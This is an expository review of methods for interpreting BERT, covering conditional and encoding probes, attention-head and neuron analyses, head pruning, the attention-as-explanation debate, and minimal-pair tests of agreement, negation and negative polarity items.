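Description length gives "easy to extract" a definite meaning, which Pimentel and colleagues had asked for. It still depends on the probe, since researchers must choose the type of network and the training procedure. It also doesn't settle which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. The code for real tags is shorter at layer 1, but a probe can shorten the code there just by identifying the word, which was Hewitt and Liang's original concern.

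### Removing the contribution of word identity

Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing because comparing a probe's score with a baseline's can hide what a hidden state adds. For example, a hidden state might encode a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, like "store", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe on this hidden state would do worse than one on a static embedding, because most English words aren't ambiguous. The usual comparison would then suggest that the hidden state is useless for tagging, although it contains exactly the information that the embedding lacks.

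Conditional probing gives the embedding to both probes. One receives the embedding $B$ joined to the hidden state $h$, the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, and the result is the difference in performance:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The hidden state gets no credit for repeating what the embedding already provides, and no penalty for leaving it out.

The theory behind this replaces mutual information with a quantity that Xu and colleagues introduced, called $\mathcal{V}$-information. It limits the reader to a chosen family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about a property $Y$ is then the lowest that any function in the family can achieve:

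$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big]$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary uncertainty and Pimentel and colleagues' proof applies. The proof doesn't apply to a smaller family, because a computation can turn information that the family's functions can't extract into information they can. Decrypting a message does this, and running a sentence through BERT may do it too.

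Hewitt and colleagues used linear classifiers on ELMo and on the base version of RoBERTa. When they subtracted the embedding's score, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of extra information about parts of speech and its second layer had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still has more, but half of its original lead came from word identity. On this evidence, selectivity ranked the two layers incorrectly where accuracy had ranked them correctly, though it did show that word identity was inflating the difference.

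In RoBERTa, the usual comparison showed information about parts of speech declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that this decline is in information the embedding already contained, while information from context lasts much deeper into the network. Consistent with this, Li and Subramani found that a linear probe recovers a word's dictionary form less accurately in higher layers. Researchers may therefore have mistaken a loss of information about word identity for a loss of grammatical information in some of BERT's layer-by-layer curves. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing did not change the trends across RoBERTa's layers.

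### Simple or complex probes

The best argument for simple probes is that they test a claim that could easily have been false. For example, training BERT to predict masked words did not guarantee that a linear map could recover tree distances from its hidden states, which is what Hewitt and Manning's structural probe tests. A large neural probe tests almost no such claim, because with enough data it could learn any task from any representation that keeps sentences distinct. Simple probes also resemble BERT's attention heads, which use linear maps to compute queries, keys and values from the hidden states. Information that a linear probe can extract is therefore at least in a form that the next layer could use directly.

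The best argument for complex probes is that nobody knows in advance how a network stores grammar, so a simple probe may miss some of it. The 4.9-point gap between the bilinear probe and the larger neural probe on ELMo is an example. For some purposes, it also doesn't matter how easily the information can be extracted. Someone checking whether a speech model's hidden states reveal a speaker's identity, and so threaten their privacy, should use the strongest probe available.

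"Simple" is also hard to define. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is wide enough, so the number of layers doesn't measure complexity.

The two sides interpret some of the same evidence differently. Hewitt and Liang found that their neural tagging probe often labelled "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the neural probe combined two clues, the final "s" that suggests a plural and the capital letter that suggests a name, into a category that ELMo doesn't represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the neural probe is less likely to mislead because it made fewer mistakes overall. Its advantage of only 0.1 points is weak support for that reply, but Hewitt and Liang's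 explanation is also a guess.

For most questions about BERT, the argument for restricted probes is stronger. Pimentel and colleagues' own proof shows that the total amount of information is the same for every network that keeps sentences distinct, so researchers who want to learn about BERT in particular have to test what a restricted probe can extract. The argument for complex probes still implies that a low score from a simple probe is poor evidence that BERT lacks a property.

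Belinkov describes a later compromise, proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, which is to test a range of probes and report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Cao, Sanh and Rush removed some of the original network's weights instead of adding a large classifier, and got a better trade-off than a non-linear probe did. Other methods train no parameters. One, for example, groups hidden states into clusters and checks whether the clusters match a linguistic category.

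Belinkov recommends measuring a probe's complexity to find out how easy a property is to extract, and altering the hidden states to find out whether the network uses it. He doubts that probes can support absolute claims about the "quality" of a representation, but thinks that with good controls they can support relative claims, for example that one layer makes tags easier to extract than another.

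Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on datasets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from these models. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the model had any reason to learn the property for its task.

### Predicting hidden states from linguistic features

All these methods predict a linguistic property from the hidden states. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reversed this with an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden states from linguistic features. Neuroscientists already use this design to study brain activity. An encoding probe can compare features because it measures each one by how much of the same hidden states it helps to predict. A normal probe can't make this comparison, since accuracies on different tasks, such as 95% on one and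 70% on another, have no common scale.

For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues compared two groups of features. The syntactic group contained a word's part of speech, its dependency label, its depth in the tree, its position, and the depth and length of the whole sentence. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical annotations. The lexical group was the word's fastText embedding. They took about 180,000 tokens from transcripts of audiobooks, used 80% of them to fit a linear model that predicts all the numbers in a hidden state, and tested it on the rest. The score is the unexplained variance,

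$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the hidden states around their mean. They then left out one group of features, fitted the model again and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. If it goes from 0.50 to 0.56 without the syntactic features, for example, those features account for 6% of the variance that nothing else in the model can explain.

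At every layer of BERT, removing the lexical features increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic ones did. But removing the syntactic features also increased it, even though the model still had the word embeddings. The syntactic information in BERT's hidden states therefore isn't just a side effect of knowing which words tend to be nouns or verbs. Hewitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for RoBERTa earlier, from the opposite direction.

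The two kinds of probe can disagree widely on models trained on speech. In one version of wav2vec2, a normal probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but phonetic features accounted for more of the hidden states than the speaker's identity did. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers. A normal probe could still recover speech sounds from its top layers with some success, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers.

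The comparison between words and syntax in BERT calls for caution. Shen and colleagues point out that a feature group can contribute more simply because it is larger or richer. A fastText vector describes a word in much finer detail than a part-of-speech tag and a few numbers describe its grammar. The linear model also misses anything that BERT encodes non-linearly. The share of variance that a feature explains doesn't measure how important it is to the network, either. Whether a subject is singular or plural might account for a tiny part of a hidden state and still determine whether BERT predicts "was" or "were".

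## Reading attention heads and neurons directly

A probe's score is hard to interpret partly because the probe learns from labelled data. Attention weights require no extra training, because BERT computes them whenever it processes a sentence. Researchers can therefore compare the weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base with the trees in a treebank.

### What a head's weights mean

A head scores the match between one token's query and every token's key, and the weights are the exponentials of these scores divided by their sum. With the two special tokens, "She bought fresh flour" has six tokens. Suppose that in some invented head, "flour" has a score of 3 with "bought" and 0 with everything else, including itself. Since $\exp(3) \approx 20.1$ and $\exp(0) = 1$, the weight on "bought" is $20.1/25.1 = 0.80$, and each of the other five tokens gets 0.04. Suppose also that the other three words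 have a score of 3 with SEP and 0 with the rest. Each row of the table gives the weights for one word:

| From | CLS | she | bought | fresh | flour | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| bought | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| fresh | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| flour | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

This head attends from the object to the verb, because the largest weight in the object's row is on the verb. A head that attends from the verb to the object would have its 0.80 weight in the row for "bought", under "flour". One sentence is not enough to call it an "object head". The pattern has to hold for most objects in a treebank, and more often than guessing from word order would be right.

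### Heads that match grammatical relations

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each head of BERT-base as a classifier that needs no training. For every word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, ignoring CLS and SEP. When the tokeniser split a word, they summed the weights going to its pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. They compared the predictions with trees from the Penn Treebank, scoring the two directions of each relation separately.

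The baseline picks the word at a fixed distance, using whichever distance works best for each relation. For an object, it picks the word two to the left, which is the verb in "bought the flour" but not in "bought flour".

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) applied nearly the same method to BERT-large, which has 384 heads. They used a different treebank and ignored the direction of the links. The table gives the best head's percentage accuracy for each relation in both studies.

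| Relation | Clark and colleagues, best head | Position baseline | Htut and colleagues, best head | Position baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

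The result for objects is impressive in both studies. Clark and colleagues also found a head that links prepositions to their objects with 76.3% accuracy, against 34.6% for the baseline, and one that links passive auxiliaries to their verbs with 82.5%, against 40.5%. For some relations, high accuracy means little because the baseline does almost as well. The best head for noun compounds scored 70.4%, against 70.2% for the baseline.

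The best of several hundred heads could score well by luck. Htut and colleagues tested this with an untrained BERT-large. The best of its 384 heads scored between 11% and 22% on the fifteen relations they report, so luck explains very little of the result for objects.

Rogers and colleagues note that the two studies agree about objects but that the evidence on subjects, adjectives and adverbs varies. The studies differ in the size of the lead over the baseline, which rises from 13.0 points in the first study to 20.3 in the second for subjects, but falls from 7.3 to 5.3 for adjectives and from 8.6 to 5.0 for adverbs. Htut and colleagues consider their results consistent with the earlier ones, which seems fair given the different models, treebanks and scoring rules.

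One of the attention heads treats possessives differently from the treebank. In "the chef's hat", the treebank links "chef" to "hat", but the head links the possessive ending to "hat". Clark and colleagues count the head's link as correct, and argue that such disagreements show that the behaviour came from training on raw text, which contains no human annotation scheme to copy.

They also found a head in layer 5 that does fairly well at coreference. For expressions such as "she", the head's largest weight went to an earlier expression for the same person or thing 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest candidate gets 27%, choosing the nearest one with the same main word gets 52%, and a simple system of hand-written rules gets 69%. The head's accuracy is more surprising than the results on syntax because coreferring expressions are usually further apart than syntactically linked words.

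### Whole trees and combinations of heads

No single head does well on all relations. The best one in BERT-base found the correct governor for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always picks the next word to the right.

Htut and colleagues also tried to extract a complete tree from each head. They treated the weights as link strengths and computed the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the largest total weight. The trees were better than those from an untrained network but not much better than a chain that links each word to the next, even though the researchers supplied the word at the top of the correct tree. For adjectives and adverbs, the links in these trees were no more accurate than the position baseline.

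Fine-tuning on judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable barely changed these results. Fine-tuning on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, raised accuracy on clauses that act as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. But every score Htut and colleagues report for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 examples, and the gain would be four more correct answers.

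The tree might instead be spread over many heads. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combines all of them. The probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, a^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{k}_{ji}\right)$$

where $a^k_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$. The probe learns only 288 numbers, two for each head. In a second version, the numbers depend on the two words, which the probe receives as static GloVe embeddings. It can then rely on the determiner head for "the" and "cat", for example, and on the object head for "bought" and "flour".

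| Input to the probe | Words with the correct governor (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 61 |
| Attention weights and GloVe | 77 |
| Attention weights of an untrained BERT and GloVe | 30 |
| Distance between the words and GloVe | 58 |

A probe that uses only the words and the distance between them reaches 58%, so the 61% from attention alone is unremarkable. The 77% is better evidence, because it shows that replacing distance with attention, while keeping the words, adds 19 points. Another probe, described in the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), combines the attention weights between two words from every head in every layer into one vector. Its binary version reached 85.8% accuracy, and its multiclass version reached 71.9%.

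Clark and colleagues compare their 77% with the structural probe's UUAS of about 80, and suggest that BERT's hidden states don't hold much more syntax than its attention weights do. The comparison is too rough to support this because the structural probe, as they acknowledge, ignores direction, uses a single layer and learns to predict distances. Their combined probe is also a trained parser, so it raises the questions about probes that reading the weights directly was supposed to avoid.

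### Repeated patterns across heads

Many heads do nothing that looks like grammar. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, drew the weights of each head as a square image with one row and one column per token, and found five recurring patterns:

- Vertical: every token attends to the same few tokens, mostly CLS and SEP.
- Diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it.
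- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of those two.
- Block: tokens attend within their own sentence when the input has two.
- Heterogeneous: the weights vary with the input and have no fixed shape.

They labelled about 400 images by hand, trained an image classifier on them (F1 of 0.86), and applied it to versions of BERT-base fine-tuned on different tasks. They considered the heterogeneous pattern the most likely to reflect grammar or meaning. Its share ranged from 32% for recognising paraphrases to 61% for matching duplicate questions. Rogers and colleagues summarise this as less than half of the heads, which is true for only some tasks.

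These shares are an upper limit on how many heterogeneous heads encode something linguistic, since an irregular pattern could just be noise. But some diagonal heads may also matter for grammar. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects, they found mainly diagonal ones, because English subjects are often next to their verbs. They suggest studying languages with freer word order, where grammar and adjacency would be easier to separate.

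Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for semantic roles, using 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database of events and their participants. Two of the 144 heads gave unusually high weights to the annotated pairs, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". But the highest weights averaged only about 0.2, and the researchers call this limited evidence.

### Attention to the separator

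Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP, a separator token with no meaning of its own. Their inputs were mostly 128 tokens long with two separators, so if attention were spread evenly, the two would get less than 2% together. Earlier layers attend more to CLS, and the last layers attend more to full stops and commas.

In the heads that process SEP, more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other SEP. This is evidence against the explanation that SEP collects information about the whole text for other tokens to use, because SEP would then be expected to attend to many tokens.

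Clark and colleagues prefer the explanation that attending to SEP is how a head does nothing when its pattern doesn't apply, since its attention weights must still sum to one. In the object head, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP, as in the invented table above. To test the explanation, they measured how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss on predicting masked words. From layer 5 upward, where attention to SEP becomes high, changing that attention has almost no effect on the loss.

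The requirement that attention weights sum to one causes the same behaviour in much simpler systems. In the theoretical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. The effect is weaker when the attention formula is changed so that the weights can sum to less than one. Later work on BERT linked do-nothing heads to extreme values in a few hidden-state coordinates.

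### Taking the length of the vectors into account

A head's output depends on the vectors that it adds up as well as on their weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

"Attention is Not Only a Weight" proposes measuring attention from token $i$ to token $j$ by $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, the length of the vector $f(x_j)$ after it is multiplied by the attention weight $a_{ij}$. Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, and $f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)W^O$. $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn the hidden state into the head's value vector, and $W^O$ turns this into the head's contribution to the new hidden state, before weighting.

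In the invented head, the attention weight from "she" is 0.80 to SEP and 0.04 to each of the other tokens. If $f(x)$ has length 0.5 for SEP and 5 for every other token, SEP contributes a vector of length 0.4 and each other token contributes one of length 0.2, so SEP's contribution is only twice as large even though its weight is twenty times as large.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured both quantities in BERT-base on the Wikipedia texts that Clark and colleagues had used. The weights on CLS, SEP and punctuation were again very high, but their contributions were generally small. For SEP, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06. SEP's small contributions support the do-nothing explanation more directly than the earlier test did, because they show that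 little information passes from SEP to the other tokens even when the weight is large.

Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank has a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with the weights. BERT seems to reduce the influence of words such as "the" by shortening their vectors.

These results are reassuring for studies of syntax, which often leave out special tokens. Rogers and colleagues had warned that conclusions from attention between words alone aren't warranted if attention to special tokens affects the predictions. But taking the most-attended word as the prediction is still a problem, because if 95% of a word's attention goes to SEP, the top remaining word may have a weight of 2% and hardly affect the output.

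### Removing heads

The most direct way to find out whether a head matters is to remove it. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. For most heads, this made little difference. They also tested a translation model. Of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence, only 8 had a statistically significant effect when removed individually, and removing 4 of those improved the translations.

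They then removed all the heads of one layer except the best. BERT's accuracy fell by at most 0.96 points, whichever layer they chose, and no change was statistically significant. But a layer could do without most of its heads only while the other layers were intact. When they removed heads from all layers together, starting with the least important, accuracy dropped sharply after about 40% of the 144 heads, or some 58, far fewer than the 132 they would have to remove to leave one head per layer.

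Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked which heads are the last to go. They studied translation models and gave each of the 48 heads that read the English sentence a gate $g$, a number that multiplies its output. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates,

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{48} P(g_h \neq 0)$$

so that a head stayed only if it improved the translations enough to pay for itself. A higher $\lambda$ closes more gates. For English to Russian, 10 of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points.

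Most of the heads that survived longest had a recognisable function, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation. With 17 heads left, every function that Voita and colleagues had identified was still present. This is good evidence that the functions are useful for translation, but weaker evidence that the original model depended on those particular heads, because training continued during the removal and functions moved between heads. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.

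The pattern may not carry over to BERT. Rogers and colleagues cite a study by Prasanna and colleagues, who pruned BERT by importance and found that most of the surviving heads didn't have potentially interpretable patterns, even when the researchers took vector lengths into account.

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads differently, by giving every token the same weight, so the head still passed on an average of all the values. In each of their tasks, disabling some head improved the result by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from disabling the whole first layer on RTE, a small inference task.

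These results don't establish that the heads are harmful. With 144 heads to try, the best result will probably be a gain even if all the changes are noise. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so a 3.2-point gain is about nine more correct answers. Choosing the best result can't explain why disabling a random head helped on average in RTE and the paraphrase task, but both datasets are small, and models fine-tuned on small datasets vary a good deal between runs.

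Disabling either of the two semantic-role heads didn't lower the score on any task. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on semantic-role information. But another head could hold the same information, or the tasks might not require it. Rogers and colleagues add that removing single components assumes that each piece of knowledge has a specific location, whereas some knowledge seems to be spread across the network.

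Removal shows that BERT has more heads than it needs for a given task once training is over, but it may still have needed them during training. When Voita and colleagues trained translation models from scratch with the reduced sets of heads, these models nearly always did worse than the pruned ones. Heads can be both specialised and redundant. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, a model with more heads than there are features to detect can lose roughly the surplus without much harm. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also predicts both specialised heads and safe pruning, based on a theory of how much each head can store, though it cites newer work in which a head's effect depends on context and on other heads. Researchers have also suppressed syntactic attention during training, which tests whether BERT needs it.

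### Whether attention explains predictions

Jain and Wallace started a wider dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. People had been using attention weights to explain a network's answers, for instance by highlighting the words with the largest weights in a film review. Jain and Wallace tested this on simple recurrent networks with attention. The weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes with a small change in the input. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. If a classifier would rate a review as positive whether most of its attention was on "brilliant" or on "and", the weight on "brilliant" doesn't seem to explain the rating.

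Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, and had altered the weights for each example as if they were independent of the model. In a trained network, the weights can't vary that freely. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter found the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. They also argue that attention need only provide one possible explanation, so the existence of another doesn't make it wrong.

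Part of the disagreement is over the word "explanation". *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer, and an explanation can be one without being the other. The paper also describes a more direct test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the prediction changed. Ranking the words by attention combined with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the attention weight, worked better than ranking them by attention alone. Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), ask why anyone should worry whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

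The sceptics have the better case on explaining single predictions, and it is probably stronger for BERT than for the networks they tested. By layer 8 of BERT, the hidden state at "bought" contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a large attention weight on that position needn't mean that the word itself matters. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a newer language model that was instructed not to use a certain word. The model's attention to the forbidden word was almost the same when it used the word (0.011) as when it avoided it (0.012), and its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

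Clark and colleagues reply that they were instead trying to find out what BERT had learned, and a head that reliably links objects to verbs shows something BERT has learned even if BERT doesn't always use that head for a particular task. Jain and Wallace's results don't refute that claim, but they do count against inferring "BERT predicted this word because the head found the object" from "this head tracks objects".

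### The same risk with single neurons

Researchers also try to interpret neurons, meaning single coordinates of a hidden state. A common method is to run many sentences through the network, list the ones that produce the highest values for one neuron, and look for what they share. If the top ten sentences are all about sports results, researchers might call the neuron a sports neuron.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead. They repeated the procedure for the same neuron on several collections of text. The top sentences from one collection often suggested a clear concept, but those from another suggested a different one. For example, a neuron might seem to respond to sports in encyclopedia articles but to dialogue in novels. The same happened with directions in the space of hidden states, which combine many neurons.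 Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's hidden states and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a small part of English. They recommend testing any interpretation on more than one dataset.

The object heads are less prone to this problem than a neuron labeled from the ten sentences that activate it most, because the researchers scored the heads on every object in a treebank, including those the heads got wrong. Two studies with different treebanks also found such heads, though in different sizes of BERT. The evidence for the semantic-role heads comes from 473 short sentences in one database and has had no comparable check.

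## Testing BERT through the words it predicts

A fill-in-the-blank test is the kind of observational study that Hewitt described. The researcher hides one word in each sentence and counts how often BERT gives the grammatical candidate a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The test uses no probe, so a good score can't come from a probe that learned the grammar.

When "was" is masked in "The chef who ran to the stores was out of food", BERT passes if it gives "was" a higher probability than "were", whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. Guessing would score 50%. The sentences with "was" and "were" form a minimal pair, which means they differ in one detail and only one is grammatical. BERT predicts one wordpiece per mask token, so both candidate words must be single entries in its vocabulary.

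### Scoring a whole sentence

Hiding one word doesn't work for "The boys wonder whether the doctors ever left" and "The boys ever wonder whether the doctors left", because "ever" has moved. A left-to-right model can score such sentences by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it. BERT uses the words on both sides, so researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the originals:

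$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

Here $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ hidden. The sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood, and computing it for a sentence of $n$ tokens takes $n$ runs through the network.

Suppose BERT gives the three words of "Chefs cook well" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and the words of "Chefs cooks well" probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05. The scores are $\ln 0.001 = -6.9$ and $\ln 0.00001 = -11.5$, so the grammatical sentence scores higher. The wrong verb lowers two of the probabilities, because "cooks" is unlikely after "chefs" and "chefs" is unlikely before "cooks".

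The result isn't the true probability of the sentence. In "San Francisco", each word is easy to predict from the other, so both get high probabilities even if the name is rare. This matters less for minimal pairs, since the two sentences share most of their words.

### Subject-verb agreement

In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) expected BERT to do badly on syntax because it gets word order only from the position vectors in its input, whereas an LSTM processes words in order. He took three sets of sentences already used to test LSTMs, the first from a study he had co-written, and hid the verbs for BERT to predict.

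The sentences in the first set came from Wikipedia. In each one, all the nouns between the subject and the verb differ from the subject in number, like "stores" in the chef sentence. A network that copied the number of the nearest preceding noun would get every sentence wrong. BERT-base was right in 97% of sentences with one such noun and 97% of those with four, and BERT-large was right in 97% and 96%, respectively.

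BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it might have seen these sentences. Word association could also help, since in "The dogs near the tree bark" the verb suits only one of the nouns. The second set replaces the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, which removes both kinds of help. BERT-base scored 83% and BERT-large 80%, compared with 74% for an LSTM in earlier work. But only 72 of these 383 pairs have a misleading noun between subject and verb, so most are a weak test of syntax.

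The third set has simple sentences built from patterns. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of these patterns, with invented examples. The figures for the LSTM and people come from the researchers who built the set.

| Position of the verb | Example | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | The chef *laughs* | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
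| In a reported clause | The guards said the chef *laughs* | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The chef near the guards *laughs* | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| After a clause about the subject | The chef who likes the guards *laughs* | 84 | 85 | 56 | 88 |
| After a clause with its own subject | The chef that the guards like *laughs* | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |

Goldberg warns against comparing these columns directly. BERT sees the words after the verb, it was trained on more text than the LSTM, and he had to drop pairs whose verbs aren't single wordpieces. The results still show that BERT does about as well as people on several of the harder patterns. The larger model was often no better than the smaller one.

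Matching the verb to the nearest noun can't explain the scores, because that rule fails in the last three rows whenever the nouns differ in number. Matching it to the first noun of the sentence works in those rows but fails in the reported clause, where BERT still scored well above 50%. Goldberg concludes that BERT makes real syntactic generalisations. That seems right for agreement in English, though the test doesn't show how BERT makes them.

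*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extends the test to more languages and to other kinds of agreement, such as that between adjectives and nouns. BERT again did well, and only slightly worse when the words were further apart or when there were more distracting nouns. The paper also points out that other words can give away the answer. For example, the article before a hidden French noun can still show whether the noun is singular or plural.

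### Role reversal and negation

Agreement is a matter of grammar alone. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested whether BERT's predictions also fit the meaning of a sentence. She took her sentences from experiments in which people notice a difference when they have time to fill in a blank, but a fast electrical brain response does not reflect it. The sentences were therefore likely to be difficult for a network that does not use part of the context.

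One set of sentence pairs reverses who does what. "Served" fits "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" much better than "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ___". BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the sentence where it fits for 75% of the pairs, and BERT-large did so for 86.4%. But when Ettinger required the two probabilities to differ by more than 0.01, these figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. Among people, the share who chose the verb differed between the two sentences by 0.233 on average.

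BERT-large ranked "served" first in both versions of the waitress sentence, although the word's probability was 0.6 lower in the version where it was wrong. The model was sensitive to the reversal but did not predict a better verb. The most common human answer was among BERT-large's top five predictions for only 37.5% of all the items. Ettinger therefore attributes the failures to weak knowledge of events and roles, not to an inability to tell the word orders apart.

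The results on negation are much worse. For "A robin is a ___", both sizes of BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they ranked the true word higher for all 18 subjects tested. They still ranked "bird" higher when the sentence was changed to "A robin is not a ___", and ranked the false word higher for all 18 subjects.

However, people rarely write sentences like "A robin is not a tree", and BERT was trained to predict text rather than judge truth. In more natural negative sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", BERT-base gave the true word the higher probability in 87.5% of cases and BERT-large in 100%. In less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very ___", neither model ever did. All these percentages are multiples of 12.5, so each is probably based on about eight sentences. Ettinger suspects that the first kind of statement is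 more frequent in BERT's training text.

These results are strong evidence that BERT doesn't apply a general rule for "not" when it predicts words. Its hidden states could still encode information about negation that BERT doesn't use in these predictions.

### One question, five methods

The way a test is scored can change its result, even with the same network and sentences. *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with "any" and "ever". These are negative polarity items, words that need a licensor such as "not", "rarely" or "only". "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" isn't. The word must also be within the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence that the licensor affects. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is unacceptable because "any" is outside the negation's scope.

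Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences with nine kinds of licensor and tested BERT-large on them in five ways. For the first three, they fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as acceptable or unacceptable.

| Method | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | Label each sentence correctly | Perfect after training on the same kind of licensor, often worse on a new kind |
| Pairs, strict | Label both sentences of a minimal pair correctly | Nearly perfect if the pair differs in "any" or "ever", worse if it differs in licensor or scope |
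| Pairs, lenient | Give the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect for almost everything |
| Fill in the blank | Give the acceptable word the higher probability | 76 to 93% if the pair differs in "any" or "ever", very uneven if it differs in the licensor |
| Probe | Detect the licensor, the item and the scope from frozen hidden states | Nearly perfect for licensors, inconsistent for scope |

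The strict and lenient scores come from the same classifier. Suppose it gives the acceptable sentence a 0.9 chance of being acceptable and the unacceptable sentence 0.7. The lenient method counts this as a success because 0.9 is higher. The strict method counts it as a failure because both numbers are above 0.5, so the classifier has labelled both sentences acceptable. The lenient scores alone would suggest that BERT has almost nothing left to learn about these words.

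The probe's success with licensors means little, because a baseline that combines static word embeddings and ignores word order did equally well. Detecting a licensor only requires spotting a word like "not". BERT was less reliable on scope, which depends at least on word order. The fill-in-the-blank test couldn't measure scope, because the two sentences in each scope pair differ in where a word appears.

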